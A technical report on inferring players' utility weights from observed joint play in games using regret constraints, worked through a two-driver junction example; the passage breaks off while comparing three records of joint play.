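# Inferring players' utility weights from joint play with regret constraints

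## What is observed and what is to be inferred

Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer the preferences of several interacting decision-makers from a record of what they did, whereas ordinary game theory predicts behaviour from preferences. The central question in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) is which utility functions could have generated the observed equilibrium behaviour. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the player likes better. An equilibrium is a pattern of play in which no player could do better by changing only their own conduct.

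The problem has practical uses in traffic routing, electricity markets and auctions, and economists have long worked on versions of it. They estimate firms' costs and buyers' tastes from sales figures, in one case to examine whether breakfast cereal makers had fixed their prices. A description of past behaviour is often easier to obtain, but it is little help in predicting what people will do in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, economists could not tell directly from past sales what a lower one would do, so they estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how the market would behave under other tax rates.

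### The problem with one decision-maker

Inference of this kind is simplest when only one person decides. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017), Rudolf Kalman proposed the idea in control engineering as inverse optimal control. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it the form that machine learning adopted. In that paper, a decision-maker moves through a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. Each state has a reward, and the decision-maker wants the largest total reward over time, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Reinforcement learning searches for the best policy given the rewards,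 while inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a given policy is the best and searches for rewards that would make it so.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer from 2018, gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved for such rewards. Write $a_1$ for the action that the policy picks in each state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

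On the right of the formula, $R$ lists the reward of every state. The inverse matrix turns those rewards into long-run values, the totals the decision-maker collects by starting in each state and following the policy. $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities, so the first bracket compares where $a_1$ leads with where $a$ leads. The inequality holds when no single departure from the policy, in any state, leads to higher long-run value. It is linear in $R$, so standard linear programming can search through the rewards that satisfy it. Usually a great many rewards do, including all-zero rewards.

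A separate reward for every state becomes unmanageable when there are very many states. The usual remedy is to describe each state by a short list of features, meaning quantities an observer can measure, such as a car's average speed, and to make the reward a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\,\phi_k(s).$$

The features are known, but the weights $\alpha$ are not. Abbeel and Ng used this form in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2004. They gave driving as a task where it helps, because a driver trades off many things and it is hard to specify in advance exactly how. The approach has since been used at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, which its developers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on the developers' measure of quality.

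People don't always appear to behave optimally. Dynamic discrete choice, the econometric branch of the field, accounts for this by assuming that each decision also depends on a random shock that the person feels but the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that, under the standard assumption about these shocks, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shocks. Apparent mistakes are therefore rarer when more is at stake. But this approach still measures behavior against the optimum for one person in an environment with fixed probabilities.

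### A game with unknown payoffs

With several people, the basic object is a normal-form game, which is a game written as a table. It has a finite set of players, each with a finite list of actions, and the table has one cell for every combination of actions. In the textbook version, each cell holds one payoff per player. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) defines an inverse game as the same object without the payoffs but with the players' observed behaviour.

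The observer has the players' joint play, which gives a probability for every cell of the table. In practice, this is the share of recorded occasions on which the players ended up in that cell. I write $\sigma(a)$ for the probability of the combination $a$.

 With a finite record the observed shares only approximate the true probabilities, as with any sample.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, carried features and weights over to this setting. In place of a payoff, each cell holds a list of features for each player, $\phi_i(a)$, and the player's utility is the weighted sum

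$$u_i(a \mid w) = w \cdot \phi_i(a).$$

The longer version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018), gives the example of several drivers who each choose a route over shared roads. Each cell of the table is a complete set of the drivers' travel plans. Anyone can measure each driver's travel time, distance, average speed and number of intersections under those plans, but how much the driver minds each of them is a matter of taste.

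A feature in the weighted sum can itself be a square or a product of other quantities. Utility therefore has to be linear in the unknown weights but need not be linear in the players' decisions, as Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) stress in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*. The weighted sum also keeps the number of unknowns small. A table with two players and two actions each has eight payoffs, and two weights may be enough to determine them all. Barbara and colleagues instead treat every payoff as a free parameter.

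Waugh and colleagues assume that all players share one set of weights, which lets the observer treat the players as interchangeable and pool the evidence from all of them. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, give each player separate weights. The difference is mostly one of notation, because separate weights can be written as one shared set. To do this, the observer lengthens the list of features to include a block for each player, and sets a player's features to zero outside that player's block. A model can also combine shared and separate parameters. Feik and colleagues model twenty firms selling in seven markets, with a single list of unknowns that includes the base level of demand in each market, which affects every firm selling there, and production costs that affect only one firm. Assuming that real people share the same weights is still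 a substantial claim, because a single estimate for a cautious driver and a reckless one may describe neither of them.

### The junction game

The rest of this report uses a small example. Two drivers reach a junction at the same moment from different roads, and each chooses Go or Stop. If only one goes, that driver makes progress, which has weight $p$. If both go, they crash, which has weight $c$, normally a negative number. A driver who stops gets 0, whatever the other does. Each cell lists driver 1's utility and then driver 2's.

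| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 goes** | $c,\ c$ | $p,\ 0$ |
| **Driver 1 stops** | $0,\ p$ | $0,\ 0$ |

The two features are progress and crash. Driver 1's features are (1, 0) after going alone, (0, 1) after a crash and (0, 0) after stopping. The table gives both drivers the same weights, $p$ and $c$; with separate weights, it would contain $p_1$, $c_1$, $p_2$ and $c_2$. The observer knows the features and sees which cell each meeting ends in, and must infer $p$ and $c$.

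Games like this are standard teaching examples. The lecture notes *Correlated equilibrium* include one with a payoff of 1 for going alone and −100 for a crash. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues study a similar but more detailed game in a traffic simulator. Its features come from each car's speed and distance, and measure such things as urgency and the risk of a near-collision.

### Why one driver's optimum is not enough

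Suppose driver 2 goes with probability $q$, independently of what driver 1 does. Going then gives driver 1 an average of $(1-q)p + qc$, and stopping gives 0. With $p = 1$ and $c = -100$, going is the better choice only if $q$ is below 1/101. Driver 1's best action therefore depends on how likely driver 2 is to go, and the same is true in reverse. As Waugh and colleagues put it, a player "cannot myopically maximize its reward" and has to think about what the others may do.

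Measuring how often driver 2 goes and treating that frequency as a fixed background can misrepresent joint play. Suppose a traffic light lets each driver go half the time while stopping the other. Joint play then puts probability 1/2 on each of the two cells where one driver goes alone, and zero on the other two. Each driver goes half the time, but if they chose independently at that rate, they would crash in a quarter of their meetings on average.

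Suppose an observer has only these separate frequencies and applies the single-agent method to driver 1. A driver who sometimes goes and sometimes stops, for no visible reason, is behaving optimally only if the two actions are equally good, which requires $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}c = 0$, or $c = -p$. The observer would reach the absurd conclusion that a crash is exactly as bad as getting through the junction is good. The joint play shows that driver 1 went only when driver 2 stopped, which was right for any positive $p$, and stopped only when driver 2 went, which was right for any negative $c$, including −100.

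The University of Pennsylvania's *NETS 412* lecture notes point out that play at a traffic light is rational even though it cannot be a Nash equilibrium, because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. Given the light's advice, following it is each driver's best response. Correlation can also arise without a physical signal, when people meet repeatedly and adjust to one another.

A single-agent observer who can see the signal can make sense of driver 1's behaviour by including the colour of the light in the description of the state. But this still treats driver 2 as a fixed part of the road, when driver 2 also has preferences. If the authorities double the fine for causing a crash, driver 2 may drive differently too, and the old probabilities would then no longer describe what driver 1 faces. This matters because a main reason for inferring the weights was to predict behaviour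 when circumstances change.

### Deviations and what they gain

There is something in the single-agent condition that does survive the move to games. Ng and Russell's inequality compares what the decision-maker did with a departure from it, and an observer can make the same comparison for one player while leaving everyone else's actions as they were. A deviation is a rule for doing so. It takes each action of one player and names the action to play in its place, possibly the same one. The gain from a deviation $f$ in a given cell is

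$$u_i(f(a_i), a_{-i} \mid w) - u_i(a \mid w) = w \cdot \left[\phi_i(f(a_i), a_{-i}) - \phi_i(a)\right],$$

where $a_i$ is the player's own action and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of the others. For driver 1 the gains are as follows.

| What happened | Driver 1's utility | Gain from the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 went, driver 2 stopped | $p$ | $-p$ |
| Both went | $c$ | $-c$ |
| Driver 1 stopped, driver 2 went | $0$ | $c$ |
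| Both stopped | $0$ | $p$ |

Neither driver knows the whole cell when choosing, so a gain in a single cell proves little. After a crash, for example, anyone would rather have stopped. The relevant quantity is the average gain over joint play. Suppose a camera records 100 meetings, in which driver 1 goes alone 48 times, driver 2 goes alone 47 times, both stop 4 times, and they crash once. Had driver 1 always stopped, the average gain would have been $-0.48p - 0.01c$. Had driver 1 always gone, it would have been $0.04p + 0.47c$. The observer can calculate the coefficients of $p$ and $c$ from the record and the features, without knowing the drivers' tastes. The weights enter linearly, as the rewards did in the single-agent problem.

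With $p = 1$ and $c = -10$, the two averages are −0.38 and −4.66, so driver 1 had no reason to adopt either rule. With $c = -100$ the first rises to +0.52, so someone who minded crashes that much would have done better never to enter the junction. Perhaps driver 1 minds them less, or perhaps driver 1 does mind them that much and misjudged one meeting out of a hundred. In the second case, an observer who insists that no gain was possible will reject the true weights. Waugh and colleagues replace the assumption of optimality with one about regret, the largest average gain available from a specified set of deviations. They assume only that players prefer joint play with less regret to joint play with more, not that the players' regret is in fact low. Feik and colleagues assume more, looking for weights under which the observed play is close to an equilibrium, so that nobody could have gained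 much by deviating. Whether either assumption is reasonable depends on the deviations in the set and on how people come to play as they do.

Even a sound assumption may leave much undetermined. If $c$ is −20 instead of −10, all the average gains in this record are still negative for both drivers. An observer therefore cannot tell from the hundred meetings whether a driver minds a crash ten times or twenty times as much as the driver values getting through. The other half of the problem is to find how far such uncertainty extends and what else an observer would have to know or assume to reduce it.

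## Why regret can stand in for optimality

An observer who judges players by their regret has to decide which deviations count. The usual choices all build on the gain from a single switch. When player $i$ switches from action $x$ to action $y$, the player plays $y$ on every occasion that originally had $x$ and changes nothing else. The average gain over joint play $\sigma$ is

$$g_i(x \to y) = \sum_{a:\, a_i = x} \sigma(a)\,\bigl[u_i(y, a_{-i} \mid w) - u_i(x, a_{-i} \mid w)\bigr].$$

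The sum covers only the cells in which the player chose $x$, so switching away from a rare action usually gains little on average, even if that action was a bad mistake every time.

Internal regret is the largest gain from any one switch. Swap regret is the gain from replacing every action at once, each by its own best substitute. External regret is the gain from having played the best fixed action throughout. In symbols,

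$$R_i^{\text{int}} = \max_{x,y}\, g_i(x \to y), \qquad R_i^{\text{swap}} = \sum_x \max_y\, g_i(x \to y), \qquad R_i^{\text{ext}} = \max_y \sum_x g_i(x \to y).$$

The formulas for swap and external regret differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Swap regret allows a different substitute for each action, while external regret uses the same substitute for every action. Switching an action to itself gains nothing, so internal and swap regret are never negative. External regret is negative when the player did better than any fixed action would have done. The review article *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses "internal regret" as another name for swap regret, whereas *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) distinguishes the two.

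In the junction game, the distinctions between internal, swap and external regret hardly matter. "Always stop" changes only the meetings in which driver 1 went, so it is the same deviation as switching from Go to Stop. In the record of 100 meetings, with $p = 1$ and $c = -100$, this was the only change that would have helped driver 1, so all three regrets equal its gain of 0.52. With $c = -10$, both switches would have made driver 1 worse off, so internal and swap regret are zero and external regret is negative. A player can have no external regret and still have a profitable switch only with at least three actions.

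### One switch or many at once

Waugh and colleagues prove that swap regret is never far from internal regret if players have few actions. Where no player has more than $A$ actions,

$$R^{\text{int}} \le R^{\text{swap}} \le A \cdot R^{\text{int}}.$$

The first inequality holds because a single switch is itself a rule for replacing actions (it leaves all but one unchanged), and the best rule from a larger set cannot do worse than the best from a smaller one. The second holds because swap regret is a sum of at most $A$ terms, one for each of the player's actions, and no term is larger than internal regret.

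It follows that internal and swap regret reach zero together, so an observer who assumes that players have no regret can use either. Peng and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* that the choice matters more when the tolerance is above zero. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player who picks uniformly at random among $n$ actions has internal regret of at most $1/n$, because each action is played rarely. Suppose one action out of a hundred always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. Random choice earns 0.01 on average, and replacing any single action with another would add at most 0.01, but swap regret is 0.99. An observer who accepted all weights with internal regret below 0.02 would therefore accept weights under which this player earned only 1% of the available payoff.

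Internal regret has the advantage of involving far fewer deviations than swap regret. A player with $A$ actions has $A(A-1)$ possible switches from one action to another, but $A^A$ swap functions, because each action can be assigned any of the $A$ actions as its substitute, even one already assigned to another action. With ten actions, there are 90 switches and ten billion swap functions. The method of Waugh and colleagues attaches a separate set of unknowns to every deviation, which makes swap functions impractical in all but tiny games. Checking a single candidate set of weights is easier, because the formula above gives swap regret from the gains of the $A(A-1)$ switches, without listing the swap functions.

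### Rational players with a common prior

Joint play with no swap regret for any player is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In the textbook definition, a mediator, such as a traffic light, draws a cell of the table from a known distribution and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player who has heard their action can do better by playing something else, provided that the others follow the mediator. For a player told to play $x$, this means that $g_i(x \to y) \le 0$ for every $y$. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player can do better by committing to one fixed action before hearing anything, which is the condition of zero external regret. As Hartline notes, either concept becomes Nash equilibrium if players must also randomise independently.

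Most situations have no mediator. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann argued that rational players produce a correlated equilibrium anyway if they have a common prior. This means they begin with the same probabilities for all the ways the situation could turn out, including what each player learns and does. They then learn different things, and each picks the action with the highest expected utility given what they have learned.

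Driver 1 may stop for different reasons, such as hearing a siren or glimpsing the other car. Given each piece of information that leads the driver to stop, stopping has at least as high an expected utility as going. Stopping is therefore at least as good on average over all the cases in which the driver stops, so switching from Stop to Go has no expected gain. The same reasoning applies to every action and every player, and because the players share the same prior, one distribution satisfies all the conditions at once.

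This averaging step is useful to an observer, who sees what the drivers did but doesn't know about the sirens and glimpses. The inequalities for a correlated equilibrium hold even if players know much more than their actions reveal. But the observer must also assume that the prior matches the frequencies in the record. Otherwise, players who have no regret by their own probabilities may have a lot of regret by the observer's.

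The common prior is a strong assumption, because it implies that people disagree only when they have different information. Suppose instead that each driver is convinced, without evidence, that the other always stops. Both then go, since that maximises their expected utility given what they believe. They crash every time, and with $c = -10$ each would gain 10 per meeting by stopping. Without a common prior, rationality rules out only actions that no belief about the other players could justify. For $p > 0$ and $c < 0$, some belief justifies each action at the junction. An observer who saw only crashes could therefore infer hardly anything about how much the drivers mind crashing.

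### Players who learn

Drivers would revise beliefs that repeatedly led to crashes. A second justification for regret therefore starts from repeated experience and assumes nothing about priors. If each player's swap regret shrinks towards zero over many rounds, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria by definition. This justification still needs a proof that players can feasibly make their swap regret shrink without knowing each other's utilities.

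Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra gave such a proof in 1997, using an idea from weather forecasting. Peng and Rubinstein explain that a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. A forecaster who says 30 per cent on days when it rains half the time has reason to regret not having said 50. In a game, each player can forecast what the others will do and choose the best response to the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, the action chosen in response to a given forecast was the best one for all the rounds with that forecast. The rounds in which a player chose $x$ consist of one such group for each forecast that led to $x$, so no switch from $x$ would have gained anything overall. The reasoning is the same as Aumann's, with an accurate record of forecasts in place of the common prior.

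In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published a procedure that needs no forecasts. Each player works out from the record how much they would have gained so far by switching from their last action, $x$, to each other action. The player then moves to an action $y$ with a probability proportional to that gain, if it is positive, and plays $x$ again with the remaining probability. When everyone does this, all the positive gains shrink to zero in the long run.

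The most general method comes from Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, who showed how to turn any method for keeping external regret low into one that keeps swap regret low. Many methods of the first sort exist. A common one is exponential weights, which gives each action a weight that grows with the payoffs it would have earned so far and then chooses actions in proportion to their weights. Hartline sets out the conversion in these steps:

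1. Run one copy of the external-regret method for each action. In every round, each copy produces a set of probabilities for all the actions.
2. Find overall probabilities $\alpha$ with the following property. If the player picks a copy according to $\alpha$ and then picks an action according to that copy, each action $x$ comes up with probability $\alpha(x)$ again.
3. Play an action drawn from $\alpha$.
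4. Feed each copy the payoffs of all actions in that round, multiplied by the probability $\alpha$ of the copy's own action.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The copy for A gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the copy for B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The overall probabilities are then 2/3 and 1/3, because $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.6) = \tfrac{2}{3}$. Such probabilities always exist, since they are a stationary distribution of a finite Markov chain, and every finite Markov chain has one.

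Step 4 divides each round's payoffs among the copies. The copy for $x$ has low external regret on its share, so no fixed replacement for $x$ would have done much better there. Step 2 ensures that the copies' payoffs add up to the player's. Summing the copies' regret bounds therefore shows that the player could not have gained much by replacing each action with its own best substitute. This possible gain is the player's swap regret, which is at most $kr$ if there are $k$ actions and each copy has external regret of at most $r$ per round.

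All these results concern long-run frequencies, and the players' behaviour need not settle down. Hartline describes two people playing a version of rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for ties. They take turns choosing the best response to the other's last action, and cycle through the same six combinations of actions forever. Their play is predictable, and the frequencies form a correlated equilibrium. The lack of convergence does not hinder inference, because an observer works from the frequencies.

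The number of rounds needed is a greater difficulty. For payoffs between 0 and 1, exponential weights has external regret of at most $2\sqrt{\ln k / n}$ per round after $n$ rounds. Hartline's best bound for the conversion is $2\sqrt{k \ln k / n}$. With ten actions, these bounds guarantee regret of at most 0.1 after about 920 and 9,200 rounds respectively. Peng and Rubinstein found an algorithm that needs far fewer rounds when there are very many actions, but the number grows exponentially as the permitted regret falls, and they prove that every algorithm faces a trade-off of this kind.

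Slow learning can also reduce a player's payoff. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, simulated a game in which two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, worth 1 to that player and 0.1 to the other. Over 1,000 rounds, a player using exponential weights earned an average of 0.70 per round against an opponent using the Blum and Mansour method, who earned 0.36. The exponential weights player learned faster and settled on its preferred action early, and its opponent adapted. When Xu and colleagues raised the slower player's learning rate, the averages became 0.53 and 0.55. The two methods offer the same long-run guarantee when each player has only two actions, as here, so the gap had to do with speed. The result still weakens the case that sensible players will always choose to minimise swap regret, because in short games they may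 prefer a faster method that controls only external regret.

### Why low external regret is too weak

External regret is the weaker condition, and play that no sensible person would choose can satisfy it. Suppose Row wants to meet Column, who goes to either place a or place b. Row can reach a by a free road (action A) or a toll road (action D), and can reach b only by a free road (action B). A meeting is worth 1 to Row and the toll costs $d$.

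| Row's utility | Column goes to a | Column goes to b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** (free road to a) | $1$ | $0$ |
| **B** (free road to b) | $0$ | $1$ |
| **D** (toll road to a) | $1 - d$ | $-d$ |

For any positive $d$, the toll road is strictly dominated, meaning that A is better than D whatever Column does. Suppose that half the time Row takes the toll road and Column goes to a, and half the time both go to b by the free roads. Row's average utility is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-d) + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - d/2$. Always playing A or always playing B would give $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and always playing D would give less. External regret is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} - (1 - d/2) = (d-1)/2$, which is at most zero when $d \le 1$. If Column wants only to meet Row, Column has no regret either, and the play is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

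With $d = 0.2$, for example, Row averages 0.9, while the best fixed action gives only 0.5. Row does better because Row always ends up where Column is, which no fixed action could achieve. Comparing Row with fixed actions therefore doesn't reveal the pointless toll. Considering a switch from D to A does, since the switch leaves Row's trips to b unchanged and saves the toll on half of all occasions, for an average gain of $d/2$. Zero internal regret thus requires $d \le 0$.

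An observer inferring $d$ from this record would reach very different answers under the two assumptions. Zero internal regret implies that Row does not mind the toll, while zero external regret allows Row to dislike paying it as much as Row likes meeting Column.

Familiar learning methods, however, would not behave like Row. Exponential weights compares the running totals of all actions, and the total for A grows by $d$ more than the total for D in every round, so D soon becomes very unlikely. Some simple methods also have stronger guarantees than external regret. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) defines regret for any chosen set of deviations, including those for external and swap regret, and studies sets between these two. It shows that online gradient descent, one of the most common learning algorithms, also has vanishing regret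 against a class of deviations that includes exchanging two actions. Exchanging A and D would gain Row $d$ times the difference between the frequencies of D and A, so vanishing regret against this exchange rules out playing D half the time and A never. Such intermediate sets matter most in games that are not written as tables. In games with many successive moves, Cai and colleagues note, any method for minimising swap regret takes a number of rounds that is exponential in either the size of the problem or the precision required.

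### How a leader can exploit external-regret learners

In some games, however, popular external-regret methods incur large internal regret. Deng and colleagues study a repeated game between a learner and an opponent, the leader, who knows how the learner works. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the leader can earn per round by publicly committing to a fixed, possibly random, strategy to which the other player responds as well as possible. Against any learner with vanishing external regret, the leader can get arbitrarily close to this value under mild conditions, essentially by playing the fixed strategy for long enough. They ask whether a cleverer leader can get more.

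The answer depends on the kind of regret. Exponential weights is a mean-based method, meaning that it almost never plays an action whose total utility so far is clearly below the best action's. The game below, in the version from Hartline's review, shows how a leader can exploit any mean-based method. Each cell lists the leader's utility first, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
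|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $0,\ \epsilon$ | $-2,\ -1$ | $-2,\ 0$ |
| **Bottom** | $0,\ -1$ | $-2,\ 1$ | $2,\ 0$ |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The leader would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the leader −2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, no response by the learner gives the leader more than 0.

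In the repeated game, the leader plays Top for the first half of the rounds and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, which earns a little, while the running total for Mid becomes heavily negative. After the switch to Bottom, the total for Left soon falls below zero and the learner moves to Right, whose total is still 0. Mid is now the best response and would earn 1 in every round, but its total takes the entire second half to recover from the first. While the learner plays Right, the leader earns 2 per round, which averages about 1 per round over the whole game.

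By the end the learner has earned roughly 0 per round. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned about 0, and always playing Left about −1/2, so external regret is negligible. But the learner played Right only while the leader was playing Bottom, and playing Mid instead would have gained 1 in each of those rounds, which make up nearly half the total. Internal regret is therefore about 1/2. An observer who assumed zero internal regret would reject the learner's true utilities, while one who assumed only zero external regret would keep them, along with many others. The weaker assumption is safer if players learn in this way, which is an empirical question.

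A leader cannot exploit a learner with vanishing swap regret in this way. Deng and colleagues prove this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the leader played some mixture of Top and Bottom. If swap regret is close to zero, Right must be nearly a best response to that mixture. The leader could have committed to the same mixture and received the same response, so the leader's average payoff over these rounds cannot be much above the Stackelberg value. The same holds for the learner's other actions, and therefore for the whole game. In the example, a method that tracks regret separately for each action would start a new tally when it moved to Right, and Mid would look attractive almost immediately.

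When a player has little at stake, it can behave quite differently with almost no regret than with none. In another of Hartline's examples, the follower loses only $\epsilon$, say 0.01, by playing the action the leader wants. A regret of $\epsilon$ per round is then enough to raise the leader's payoff from the Stackelberg value of 0 to 1. The responses of learners with low swap regret are also easier to infer. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), a leader who has to discover the Stackelberg strategy by experiment can do so quickly against such a learner in games where it would take exponentially many rounds against certain mean-based learners.

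### When external regret is enough

When each player has two actions, as at the junction, checking external regret is enough to rule out every profitable deviation. A player can deviate only by switching from the first action to the second, switching from the second to the first, or doing both. Each single switch is equivalent to always playing one fixed action, which external regret already covers. The gain from doing both is the sum of the gains from the two single switches, so it cannot be positive if neither of them is.

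The other important case is a two-player constant-sum game, in which the players' utilities add up to the same total $C$ in every cell and one player's gain is the other's loss. Waugh and colleagues show that if both players have external regret of at most $\varepsilon$, their separate frequencies form a Nash equilibrium to within $2\varepsilon$. Write $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ for these frequencies, which record how often each player chose each action regardless of what the other did. Low external regret means that player 1 could not have gained more than $\varepsilon$ by using any fixed strategy $s$ against $\bar\sigma_2$, and that player 2 could not have gained more than $\varepsilon$ by using $\bar\sigma_2$ against $\bar\sigma_1$:

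$$u_1(s, \bar\sigma_2) - u_1(\sigma) \le \varepsilon, \qquad u_2(\bar\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) - u_2(\sigma) \le \varepsilon.$$

Adding these inequalities and using $u_1 + u_2 = C$ gives

$$u_1(s, \bar\sigma_2) - u_1(\bar\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) \le 2\varepsilon,$$

so player 1 has no strategy that does much better than $\bar\sigma_1$ against $\bar\sigma_2$. The argument for player 2 is the same with the roles reversed. Deng and colleagues add that in these games no leader can do better than the Stackelberg value against any learner with vanishing external regret.

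This result applies to the players' separate frequencies, not to their joint play. The claim in Hartline's review that Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are all the same in two-player zero-sum games is slightly too strong. Suppose two people play ordinary rock-paper-scissors and always tie, with each throw used in a third of the rounds. Neither has any external regret, since every fixed throw would also average 0, and their separate frequencies are those of the Nash equilibrium. But a player who changed every rock to paper would win a third of all rounds, so their joint play is not a correlated equilibrium. An observer who relies on external regret in a constant-sum game should therefore test candidate weights against how often each player chose each action, and should not treat the joint record as a correlated equilibrium.

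## Why regret does not determine the weights

Even if an observer knows the players' joint play exactly and is right that none of them has any regret, many different weights will usually fit that play. Waugh and colleagues call the problem "fundamentally ill-posed". A simple convention removes part of the ambiguity. How much of the rest remains depends on how the players played, but one part remains however they play.

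### The cone of compatible weights

Because the weights enter every gain linearly, the average gain from a deviation $f$ by player $i$ is the product of the weights and a vector that the observer can calculate:

$$g_i(f) = w \cdot r_f, \qquad r_f = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\bigl[\phi_i(f(a_i), a_{-i}) - \phi_i(a)\bigr].$$

The player has no regret exactly when $w \cdot r_f \le 0$ for every deviation $f$ in the chosen set. With two weights, each inequality rules out everything on one side of a line through the origin. The weights that satisfy every inequality usually form a wedge with its tip at the origin. With more weights, they form a cone that contains every positive multiple of any weight vector in it and the sum of any two.

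At the junction, driver 1's inequalities are

$$\sigma_{GS}\,p + \sigma_{GG}\,c \ge 0, \qquad \sigma_{SS}\,p + \sigma_{SG}\,c \le 0,$$

where the first letter of each subscript is driver 1's action (G for Go, S for Stop) and the second is driver 2's. The first inequality means that going was at least as good as stopping over the meetings in which driver 1 went. The second means that stopping was at least as good as going over the meetings in which driver 1 stopped. Driver 2's inequalities are the same with $\sigma_{GS}$ and $\sigma_{SG}$ exchanged.

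In the earlier record of 100 meetings, with $p = 1$ and the same weights for both drivers, any crash penalty from 0.09 to 47 satisfies these inequalities, so the observer could not choose between −10 and −20.

### Zero weights, scale and tolerance

Every cone includes the all-zero weights. A player with these weights is indifferent between all outcomes and can't gain by deviating, so any behaviour is consistent with these weights. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) makes the same point about a "trivial game" that is consistent with every possible set of observations. Payoffs need not be zero for this to happen. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) notes that a game that gives every player the same payoff in every cell also fits any equilibrium.

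The scale of the weights is a separate ambiguity. If $p = 1$ and $c = -10$ leave no regret, then so do $p = 2$ and $c = -20$, because doubling the weights doubles every gain without changing its sign. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in games where players continuously steer a shared system. Only the ratios between weights can affect behaviour.

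If each driver has separate weights, the observer can rescale each driver's weights independently. The observer may then be able to infer from the record that driver 1 minds crashes more, relative to getting through, than driver 2 does, but not that driver 1 minds them more in absolute terms. Setting $p = 1$ for both drivers fixes the units but is not evidence that getting through matters equally to both.

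Scale becomes a bigger problem once the observer tolerates some regret. In the record of 100 meetings, $p = 1$ and $c = -100$ give driver 1 a regret of 0.52. Dividing both weights by 100 gives $p = 0.01$ and $c = -1$, which describe the same preferences, but the regret falls to 0.0052. An observer who accepts any regret up to 0.01 would reject the first pair and accept the second. In general, regret shrinks in proportion to the weights, so any weights satisfy any positive tolerance once they are scaled down far enough. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only if the weights are normalised. With $p = 1$, a tolerance of 0.01 means that a driver may miss out on at most a hundredth of the value of getting through per meeting.

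### Three records from the same junction

The cone's width depends on what the players did. The table gives joint play in three cases and the weights that leave neither driver any regret. Joint play is symmetric in each case, so both drivers' inequalities restrict the weights in the same way.

| | Go–Go | Go–Stop | Stop–Go | Stop–Stop | Compatible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $p \ge 0$ and $c \le 0$ |
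| **B** | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | $p \ge 0$ and $-8p \le c \le -p$ |
| **C** | 1/121 | 10/121 | 10/121 | 100/121 | $c = -10p$ |

Record A is the traffic light from earlier. Its inequalities, $0.5p \ge 0$ and $0.5c \le 0$, determine the signs of $p$ and $c$ but not their ratio. A driver who barely minds crashing and one who fears it more than anything else would both obey the light.

In record B, the first inequality is $0.32p + 0.04c \ge 0$, or $c \ge -8p$. The second is $0.32p + 0.32c \le 0$, or $c \le -p$. If $p$ is positive, a crash is therefore between 1 and 8 times as bad as progress is good. If $p$ is negative, no $c$ satisfies both inequalities.

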